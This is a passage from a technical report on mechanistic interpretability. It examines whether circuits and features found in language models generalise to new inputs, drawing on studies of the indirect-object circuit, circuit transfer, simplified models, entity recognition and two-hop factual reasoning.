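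The original circuit performed better on its own than the full model, which is odd if the circuit implements an algorithm that should fail on these inputs. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to how researchers test circuits. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths that carry the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but not the equivalent paths for "Mary". The test ablates the "Mary" paths, so the isolated circuit doesn't detect that "Mary" is repeated and always suppresses "John". In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to both repeated names.

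When the researchers searched for circuits again on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads with the same functions. The circuits needed only 10 connections beyond the original 110 for one variant, and 20 for the other, to carry the repetitions of "Mary". These circuits recovered 75% to 80% of the model's logit difference. The model clearly reused the same heads, but this was one small model, and the new sentences were fairly similar to the originals.

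A forecaster who knew the original circuit would still have made the wrong prediction. The algorithm implied that the model would fail on the longer variant, while the isolated circuit implied that the model would do about as well as on the original sentences. In fact, the model's preference for the right name fell by almost two-thirds. The heads had kept their role, but the original sentences had not fully shown what that role was. The subject was the only repeated name in those sentences, so heads that suppress the subject would have looked the same as heads that suppress any repeated name. The neuron that responds either to doctors or to men is ambiguous in the same way. Nainani and colleagues now call the heads simply inhibition heads. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. One early head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when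 that name is correct.

### The same heads with different signals

A head can also keep its job while the information that directs it changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such changes by tracing the circuit for each prompt separately. Before normalisation, the attention that a head at position d pays to position s is

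score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, with Ω = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes signals, starting with those that matter most, until the head's attention to s falls below a threshold, and it treats the removed signals as the cause of that attention. It then does the same for the components that sent them.

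On the indirect-object task, the circuits for individual prompts fell into distinct clusters, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Franco and colleagues also compared the task in four languages. The model largely reused the same components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language, and related languages had more similar circuits.

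The model again appears to reuse the same heads, but it seems to substitute different directions, which this report also counts as components. If an English localisation study were applied to questions in French, its list of important heads might therefore still hold even if its list of important directions did not. The meaning of many signals remains unclear. An automatic procedure for describing them passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

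### Overlap and transfer

Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap alone may not show whether the model reuses a circuit or substitutes another. A more direct test is transfer, in which researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests on 136 pairs of prompt sets, using four tasks and three models. Both sets in a pair posed the same task but differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. If C_i is the circuit found on set i, and f(C, D_j) is the faithfulness of a circuit C on set j, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

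Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

They counted a failure when this loss was larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. One task was to remember which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

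A one-way transfer might mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly coincide. Overlap did little to distinguish the cases. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

Finding one circuit on a wide variety of prompts may not avoid the problem. Rai and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1 8B with a dataset that was half addition and half the box task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit found on the mixture combined connections from both and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness on a varied dataset even when the model uses several mechanisms, and the model might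 use any or none of them on a new prompt.

Low overlap between circuits can be equally misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears early in the prompt, and the model must answer D when A B C appears again. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for different frequency bands looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits.

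Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". When several routes can do the same work, the search algorithm has to keep some and discard others, and a small difference in the data can affect which it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled a memorised one, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

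This result may not conflict with the language-specific signals that Franco and colleagues found, because those signals lie roughly among the features inside a component, where Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation. Their results also show that the choice of test can easily hide a difference. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, not only those the search selected. Doing so raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

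Overlap is more informative when there is a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies the circuits that language models use to rate texts. Rewording the instruction changed these circuits about as much as drawing a new sample of data. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts shared 74.9% of their connections, compared with 65–70% for two halves of the same dataset and under 5% for random circuits. Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. A forecaster would probably not have expected renaming a label to change the circuits more than rewording the whole instruction.

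Circuits found on single examples can transfer very badly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-2 has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. When the researchers applied the circuit from one sentence to another, a 0.12 probability advantage for the right form became a 0.22 advantage for the wrong one. The circuits for the two sentences shared only 13% of their connections. On a similar task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits transferred broadly when each was extracted from 1,050 examples. The two studies used different models, but averaging over many examples probably removes much of what is peculiar to each example. This makes the circuit more reliable on a typical new sentence, though it can still fail on some.

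### Stability as a sign of generalisation

If a model uses different circuits for different versions of a task, perhaps it hasn't learned a general method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, develops this idea. For every connection e in a model M, Sun measures how much the performance measure L changes when e is ablated, averaged over the examples of a subtask:

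c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)]

Sun then ranks the connections by this score for each of two subtasks and computes the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the connections have the same order of importance in both subtasks. A model is more stable the higher these correlations are on average.

In the main example, Gemma-2 2B adds two numbers of up to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks according to the lengths of the numbers. At a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups, including one for sums in which the first number was longer and one for sums in which the second was. Gemma did not treat sums such as 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike, as a model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could. Its accuracy was generally higher when the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20%. The number of groups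 depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks belong to one group.

A model can use different circuits for different inputs and still perform well. Sun had the language model phi-1.5 evaluate logical expressions. Adding parentheses to expressions that contain only "not" does not change the answer, but it changed the model's circuits and reduced its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", where parentheses can change the answer, the circuits changed too, but performance was stable. We can therefore use circuit stability to predict behaviour only if we know which inputs the model should process in the same way. This is easy to know for addition, but much less clear for requests to summarise a contract or assess a medical complaint.

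The copying results raise another difficulty, since two circuits can look different and compute the same thing. Sun accepts that the measure doesn't account for similarities between algorithms, but sees this as an advantage because a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. That is a reason to expect a correlation, and the addition results fit it. But Sun extracted the circuits from the same subtasks whose accuracy they were meant to explain, so the study doesn't show that stability on familiar subtasks predicts accuracy on others.

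### Simplified models on new structures

Researchers often simplify a component before interpreting it, for instance by examining only the few directions in which its activations vary most. A simplified component may closely match the original on familiar data but not on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by putting simplified components back into the model and comparing its predictions with the original model's.

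The first models learned a language of nested brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer, and trained on 200,000 sentences. The test was to predict the type of a closing bracket whose opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets and nearly perfect on new ones. On sentences with deeper nesting than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%. The first layer seemed to compute the depth at each position, and the second used it to attend to the most recent bracket that was still open.

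Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys by singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much they contribute to the vectors in a sample, here of 1,000 training sentences. If the columns of V_k are the first k directions, the simplified query is

q̂ = V_k V_kᵀ q

and the keys change in the same way. With only four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements, but it differed considerably on new ones. With eight directions, it failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

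An invented example shows how this might happen. Suppose one coordinate of the queries ranges from −10 to 10 in the training sentences and another ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Dropping the second coordinate changes almost no attention scores, so the simplified model looks accurate. If deeper nesting pushes that coordinate up to 5, the simplified model is missing a coordinate that now affects the scores.

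But dependence on the training sample can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Friedman and colleagues left the queries and keys unchanged and made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, which requires no data. The simplified model matched the original except on more deeply nested sentences, where it was slightly more accurate. On those sentences, the original head sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others, which the simplification prevented. Someone relying on the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original generalises.

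The researchers then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and on more deeply nested Java. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in the unseen languages than in Java. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. When they simplified one head that seemed to copy such names, the model's predictions matched the original's 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% of the time in an unseen language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

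These models are small, and each test simplified only one component. Still, the tests show that we can't predict from a close match on familiar data how large a description's errors will be on new data, or in which direction. The errors also don't imply that the original component changed its role. It may have kept doing the same computation, while the description lacked a part that was unimportant on familiar data.

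### Features that depend on the data

The same ambiguity affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features it learns depend on the text researchers run through the model. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues on a feature associated with refusing requests. The feature, found with text in chat format, failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

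This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor refusals, but the model may still represent refusal in the same way. An autoencoder trained on few refusals may just not learn a feature for it. Finding out whether the model has changed requires testing it directly, for example by checking whether adding the direction still makes it refuse.

Such tests use steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the effects of the same intervention varied greatly between inputs, and it sometimes failed or produced unintended changes. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) add that Tan and colleagues examined behaviour out of distribution and found that some concepts could not be steered. The added vector is the same each time, so its effect must depend on the rest of the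 activations. A direction's influence on the output may therefore change on a new input, even if the direction keeps its meaning.

### When two mechanisms are the same

So far "the same function" has been doing a lot of work without a definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit, and proposes five kinds of correspondence:

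- functional, if the components meet the same functional criteria;
- developmental, if they emerge at similar points in training;
- positional, if they lie at similar depths;
- relational, if they interact with other components in similar ways;
- configurational, if they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

The same kind of component can appear in different places in different models. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random weights. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more than this timing. Da Silva and colleagues found still less agreement between models when they tested three steering methods on up to 36 of them. One method, meant to bring out facts by comparing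 a model's last layer with an earlier one, improved some scores on a truthfulness test for one of the original Llama models but lowered all but one of the reported scores for Qwen 2 models.

Premise 3 concerns one model on different inputs. A head has the same position, weights and training history whatever the prompt is, so these similarities are not evidence that it keeps its role. Only its function and its relations to other components can change. In the copying experiment, circuits with different connections performed the same function. In the indirect-object experiments, heads kept their broad function while the signals between them changed.

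Almost any component looks stable if its role is described broadly enough. "This head moves information about names" would remain true under nearly all the changes above, but it is of little use for forecasting behaviour. "This head suppresses the subject" is much more useful, but it stopped being accurate when the indirect object was repeated too. We should therefore test whether the component still fits the description on which the forecast depends. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests treating circuits as functionally the same if removing each one changes behaviour in similar ways. For premise 3, this means ablating the component on both the old and new inputs and comparing the effects.

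### The circularity of extrapolation

If researchers have to run the model on the new inputs to find out whether its components keep their function, they appear to have no need for a forecast, because the same run shows them the model's answers.

Biologists face the same problem when they use animals to learn about people. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, calls it the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To infer from rats that a substance causes cancer in humans, they have to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant respects. But it seems they can't know this without already knowing how the substance affects humans.

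Steel replies that researchers need to compare the two species only at the stages of the mechanism where a difference is likely. They can identify these stages by working out the mechanism in the animal and using background knowledge. If any earlier difference would have to show up at a later stage, they need to check only the later one. His example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The important difference is how well the liver neutralises a harmful product of the toxin. Human liver tissue resembles rat liver tissue in this respect, so rats are the better guide, and researchers can establish this without exposing anyone to the toxin.

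A similar argument could be made for a language model using the indirect-object circuit. Sentences in which both names are repeated differ from the original sentences mainly in what the duplicate-token heads receive. A researcher who knew the circuit could therefore check that stage on a few such sentences, see attention divided between the two names, and forecast a weaker preference for the right answer on thousands of others. Nainani and colleagues found the divided attention only after measuring the model's performance, so their study illustrates the method but isn't a successful forecast.

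Steel's reply answers the charge of circularity well, but its conditions are hard to meet in language models. Biologists know a lot about where related species tend to differ, whereas interpretability researchers have few comparable generalisations. The effect of renaming a field label suggests that their guesses may be poor. Checking one late stage is also not enough unless every important influence passes through it. In a transformer, information can bypass that stage through the residual stream, as happens with backup heads.

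The method also needs a few inputs of the new kind and some reason to think they represent the rest. The indirect-object prompts, for example, seemed to be of one kind until researchers traced each one separately and found several clusters. If developers can't say how future inputs will be unfamiliar, they have no sample to check and no obvious stage to examine.

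## What recall and reasoning mechanisms imply for new entities and new combinations

Steel's answer to the extrapolator's circle requires knowing a mechanism in enough detail to identify where a new input might disrupt it. Researchers have studied two kinds of new input in roughly this much detail. Questions about entities that rarely appeared in the model's training data test recall, and questions that combine two facts the model has learned, but that never appeared together in training, test multi-step reasoning.

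### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model knows about an entity. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Each feature then received a score:

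s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

To find features that respond to unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. The best features were in the middle layers. One responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

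Ferrando and colleagues then tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often. This successful prediction about new entities concerns activations, not answers, and anyone who knew the release dates could have guessed that the models would not know the songs.

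The features also affect what the model says. Gemma 2's chat version sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown entities. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the smaller model's activations, it declined almost all of 100 such questions. Preventing the model from writing in that direction made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-entity direction changed the number of refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. Part of the explanation is that the attention heads that extract an entity's attributes attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known ones.

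Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features for the chat format activate the group whatever the question, so Haiku declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow Haiku to reply "Basketball".

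Suppose, as an invented example, that the default pushes towards declining with a strength of 10, and the features that promote an answer push with a strength of 6. A famous name reduces the default's strength to 1, so the model answers. A half-familiar name reduces it only to 5, but that is still less than 6, so the model answers again. If this reduction depends mainly on the name, and not on whether the weights hold the particular fact, there are four possible outcomes, because the model can answer or decline whether or not the weights hold the fact.

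| | The weights hold the fact | The weights do not hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer | Confident error |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless refusal | Justified refusal |

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it confidently named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team, it declined. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy. When the team inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

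Lindsey and colleagues began with an error they had already seen and correctly guessed what they would find inside the model, so they predicted the activations but not the error. To forecast errors, a researcher could measure the same features on a thousand names, list the people for whom the model will probably invent a paper, and only then ask the model about them. The list would have to predict errors better than one based on a crude measure of fame, such as the length of each person's Wikipedia article. It would also have to work for half-known entities, which Ferrando and colleagues discarded.

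The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 responds to "Michael Joordan", so a typo in a famous name might make the model refuse questions about that person that it could otherwise answer. A forecaster relying on a measure of fame would miss this if they corrected the spelling before looking the person up.

The mechanism also implies that the forecasts will change with the prompt's format. Without the chat format, nothing activates the default, and when Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Two other results fit the mechanism less well: activating the unfamiliar-name features was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

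### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by replacing its MLP blocks with 30 million features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. They kept the original attention patterns and traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote saying "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin is also active.

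The researchers checked the path by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

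This suggests that a model that can recall a city's state and that state's capital could combine the two facts even if they never appeared together in training. The swap gives some support for this, because the California features came from a different prompt and the rest of the path still worked. But some other swaps, those where the new place wasn't a US state, needed a stronger injection. The second lookup may therefore depend on getting its usual kind of input. Mapping one successful prompt also doesn't show whether the second lookup can use every fact the model can recall on its own.

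### Composition and comparison

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen and in which combinations. (This is a different team from the one that traced the indirect-object circuit.) The first task was composition, such as inferring from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They generated 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to others, and trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 resulting single facts.

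The researchers reserved 5% of the facts, which appeared in training only individually. They combined the other 95% into two-step facts and added some of these to the training data, 7.2 for every individual fact in the main experiment. The in-distribution (ID) test used new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used combinations of the reserved facts, which were individually as familiar as any others.

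After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of its training data but scored at most 9.2% on the ID test. With around 50 times as much training, its ID score became almost perfect. Generalising long after fitting the training data is known as grokking. On the OOD test, the model still showed no sign of generalising after two million steps. Neither more data nor larger models raised the OOD score above zero.

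To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues combined activation patching with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to show which token it most resembles. For the input (Barack, wife, birth year), the circuit works as follows:

1. The lower layers look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the vector at "wife" encodes Michelle.
2. Meanwhile, the vector at "birth year" carries that relation unchanged to layer 5.
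3. The upper layers combine the two and look up Michelle's birth year.

The second lookup happens in later layers than the first, so the model must store a fact in both the lower and upper layers to be able to use it at either step. Training favoured storing a fact in the upper layers only if it had appeared as the second step of a training example, and the reserved facts never had. Wang and colleagues checked the vectors at layer 5 on the OOD questions and found that they encoded the right person and relation. The first lookup worked, but the upper layers didn't hold the fact needed for the second.

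Storing facts twice takes less room than memorising the combinations. With 7.2 two-step facts for each single-step fact, a model that memorised everything would store 8.2 items per single-step fact, while the circuit needs at most two. Wang and colleagues think this is why continued training, which includes a penalty on large weights, eventually favours the circuit. Raising the ratio of two-step to single-step facts made generalisation faster, as this explanation implies. The explanation also implies that nothing in training favours storing a second copy of the reserved facts.

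The second task was comparison. The model learned single facts, such as people's ages, and had to say which of two people was younger or that they were the same age. Wang and colleagues again kept some facts, this time 10%, out of the training comparisons. This time the model did generalise to the reserved facts, which they describe as surprising. The circuit looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, and the upper layers compare them. Because the lookups run in parallel, the model needs only one copy of each fact, stored in the same place as all the others.

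These results suggested that the model should be able to answer the composition questions it had failed if its upper layers could use the facts in its lower layers. Wang and colleagues therefore made the last four layers share weights with the first four, adapting an earlier design called the Universal Transformer. A fact learned in one half of the network was then available in the other. The new model generalised to combinations of reserved facts, though much more slowly than to the in-distribution combinations.

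### Whether the circuit forecast the failure

Neither of Wang and colleagues' results was a forecast by the standard set out earlier. They measured the OOD failure first and then used the circuit to explain it, and their surprise at the success on comparison shows that they hadn't predicted the difference between the two tasks.

But they could have made a forecast. They traced the composition circuit on 300 examples from the training data, without using any OOD questions. Someone with only this circuit and the list of training examples could have worked out that the reserved facts would be missing from the upper layers. The reserved facts never appeared in a composition or a comparison during training, so the list alone gives no reason to expect different results on the two tasks, but the two circuits do. This is the best example so far of how a mechanism could improve on a forecast made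 without looking inside the model, although nobody tested it in advance.

The circuit alone wouldn't have been enough for the forecast either, because it shows where the second lookup takes place but not which facts are stored there. Wang and colleagues inferred those from the training data and from an argument about what training rewards. Outsiders seldom have a list of these facts for a commercial model, and even its developers would struggle to compile one.

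The change to the architecture was closer to a genuine prediction, because the explanation implied that sharing weights would help, and that could have proved false. Sharing weights did help, but the prediction was about a modified design rather than an existing model.

A follow-up, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), gives less reason for optimism about how well transformers with shared weights transfer to new facts. It finds that a grokked model may not reason through the generalising circuit, and that a model may acquire the circuit without grokking. Even a grokked model that has the circuit may not generalise as expected. On familiar data, models that have not grokked follow the same reasoning path as those that have. Finding the circuit on familiar questions would therefore not be enough to predict success with new facts, even in the architecture designed to make that success possible.

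### Intermediate answers that arrive too late

Wang and colleagues used small models and invented facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar order of events in six ordinary language models, using questions such as "Who is married to the performer of 'Imagine'?" The intermediate answer, or bridge, is John Lennon, and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers generated 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt named the song but didn't mention a performer.

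To see when the bridge appears, they copied the vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt, which makes the model describe what the vector represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the bridge in this example, they concluded that the vector encoded him. The bridge usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. The order was the same in the small models.

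They were especially interested in questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. They hypothesized that the bridge sometimes appears after the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" lets the model use its earlier layers again. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge first appeared, when it could be detected, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching at the last token could correct.

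| Model | Number of layers | Bridge appears, right answers | Bridge appears, wrong answers | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The corrections show that these models often had the necessary information but failed to use it in time. However, Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the second layer is earlier than the first, so each error had many chances to be corrected. They say the method isn't practical unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

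The timing of the bridge wouldn't predict wrong answers well either. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared clearly later when the model was wrong, but there was hardly any difference in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Knowing whether the bridge appeared at all didn't help much. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers could detect it in 46% of both the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. A late bridge may well cause some errors, but these averages give little basis for predicting them.

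### Facts learned in separate documents

If the order of the layers prevents a model from combining facts, storing the facts in the right order should help. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They first trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included a two-step question that combined them, answered with and without written reasoning. For another 243 pairs, they trained the models on only the separate facts, then tested them on the two-step question.

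The models learned the single facts perfectly but did no better than chance when asked directly for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. We would expect this from the circuit Wang and colleagues described, because the second fact in each test question had never appeared as a second step in training. The experiment isn't a strict test of that circuit, though, because it had only one two-step fact for every two single facts in the 450 pairs, and Wang and colleagues had found that generalisation is slow when this ratio is low.

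Balesni and colleagues note that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so a model limited only by order should get about half of the questions right. They then trained Llama 3 8B in stages. Training on the first fact of each pair changed only layers 0 to 12, training on the second changed only layers 12 to 24, and training on the two-step questions changed all the layers. They went through these stages twice. The model's error on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. In another experiment, they trained the model to represent the bridge at layer 10 while it read the question, which also failed.

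These are unusually direct tests of a forecast based on location, and the forecast was wrong. It may have failed because the second fact was in the right layers but in a form the model couldn't use. The model had learned where Hay was born from questions that contained the word "Hay". In the two-step question, the upper layers would have to find the same fact using an internal representation of Hay at the position of another word. When a fact had served as a second step in training, the small models had already learned it in that form. The staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so it may have stored some of them poorly.

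Balesni and colleagues did find that models can combine new facts without writing out the intermediate step when both facts appear in the same training document or prompt, or when one of them comes from the model's original training. For example, a model that has learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python will often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The circuit offers an explanation, since the model has probably recalled Python's creator as a second step many times. It also implies that a new fact should be much more useful as the first step than as the second. It would be good to test this as a prediction made before looking at the results.

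Larger models may do better on questions of this kind. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between answering directly and writing out the steps was closing as models grew, but their questions were about real entities, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. The J-space might also help. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it supports the more complex kinds of unspoken reasoning. If many later components can read an intermediate result from the J-space, the model wouldn't need separate training on a second lookup for every possible source of its input. The second fact would still have to be available in a later layer.

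### When the model writes out the steps

Balesni and colleagues' models did well on the same questions when they wrote out the steps. The circuit explains why. Once a model has written "The person Russ is married to is Hay", the name is part of the input and passes through every layer, starting from the first. The second lookup can then use whichever layers hold the fact, in the form the model learned it. Writing out the steps therefore removes the problems of order, timing and format without changing the weights.

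A model produces each token by running the whole network once, in what is known as a forward pass. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, then

yₜ is drawn from f(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where f is one forward pass. Nearly all the circuits described so far are maps of f for a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning, the process also includes the text that links one pass to the next. A 32-layer model that writes 500 tokens before its answer runs 500 passes, or 16,000 layers one after another, and each pass has a different input. A complete map of the first pass would explain the first word. It wouldn't include the intermediate results that the model has yet to write, and the components that matter could be different in every pass.

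A forecaster who relied on a map of a single pass would therefore predict that the model can't combine Russ and Hay, and would be wrong if a user let the model think aloud. The forecaster could also predict success where the model fails, because a wrong word early in the text becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Whether the model writes a wrong word in a multi-step answer may depend partly on chance, since developers usually have models choose at random among likely tokens.

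Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't fully replace a map of its components. Wang and colleagues gave two large models, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a harder version of the comparison task, which required finding a chain of facts linking two people. Guessing would score 33.3%. With a selection of relevant facts in the prompt, Gemini scored 37.3% when it answered directly. It scored only 12.0% when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly because it often concluded that the question had no answer. Even when the written reasoning led to a correct answer, it usually contained invented facts or logical errors. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a model can clearly reach a correct answer through text that doesn't justify it, so the text may omit or misstate part of what produced the answer.

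### What the labels predict

Knowing whether a task involves "reasoning" or "recall" would not have helped anyone predict these results. Composition and comparison both require a model to retrieve two facts and combine them, yet the same kind of transformer failed completely at composition and succeeded at comparison. Similarly, Haiku needs to recall something about both Michael Jordan and Andrej Karpathy, but it handles the two names differently. Evidence that reasoning and recall use partly separate components doesn't explain these differences, because they occur within each capability.

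Merullo and colleagues found that their edit to a model's weights harmed arithmetic as well as factual recall. The more strongly a task's data activated the weight directions that the edit removed, the more the edit tended to harm performance on that task. This activation predicted the harm better than the task's label did. The finding is about the effects of an edit, not about new inputs, but it shows that a measured property of the mechanism can group tasks in a way that their names do not.

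But more detail doesn't guarantee a better forecast. "The second lookup happens in later layers" is much more specific than "reasoning", but it led to the wrong expectation when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right layers. An adequate account would have to include which facts each step can access, what form of input it needs, and whether the model can write down its intermediate results. Wang and colleagues could provide most of this information because they had created every fact in the training data.

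## Forecasting behaviour before the new inputs are seen

Few developers have a complete list of the facts in their training data. They usually have a finished model and a good score on a test set. If models with equal scores always treated new inputs alike, developers could forecast their behaviour from the score without examining components.

### Equal scores, different rules

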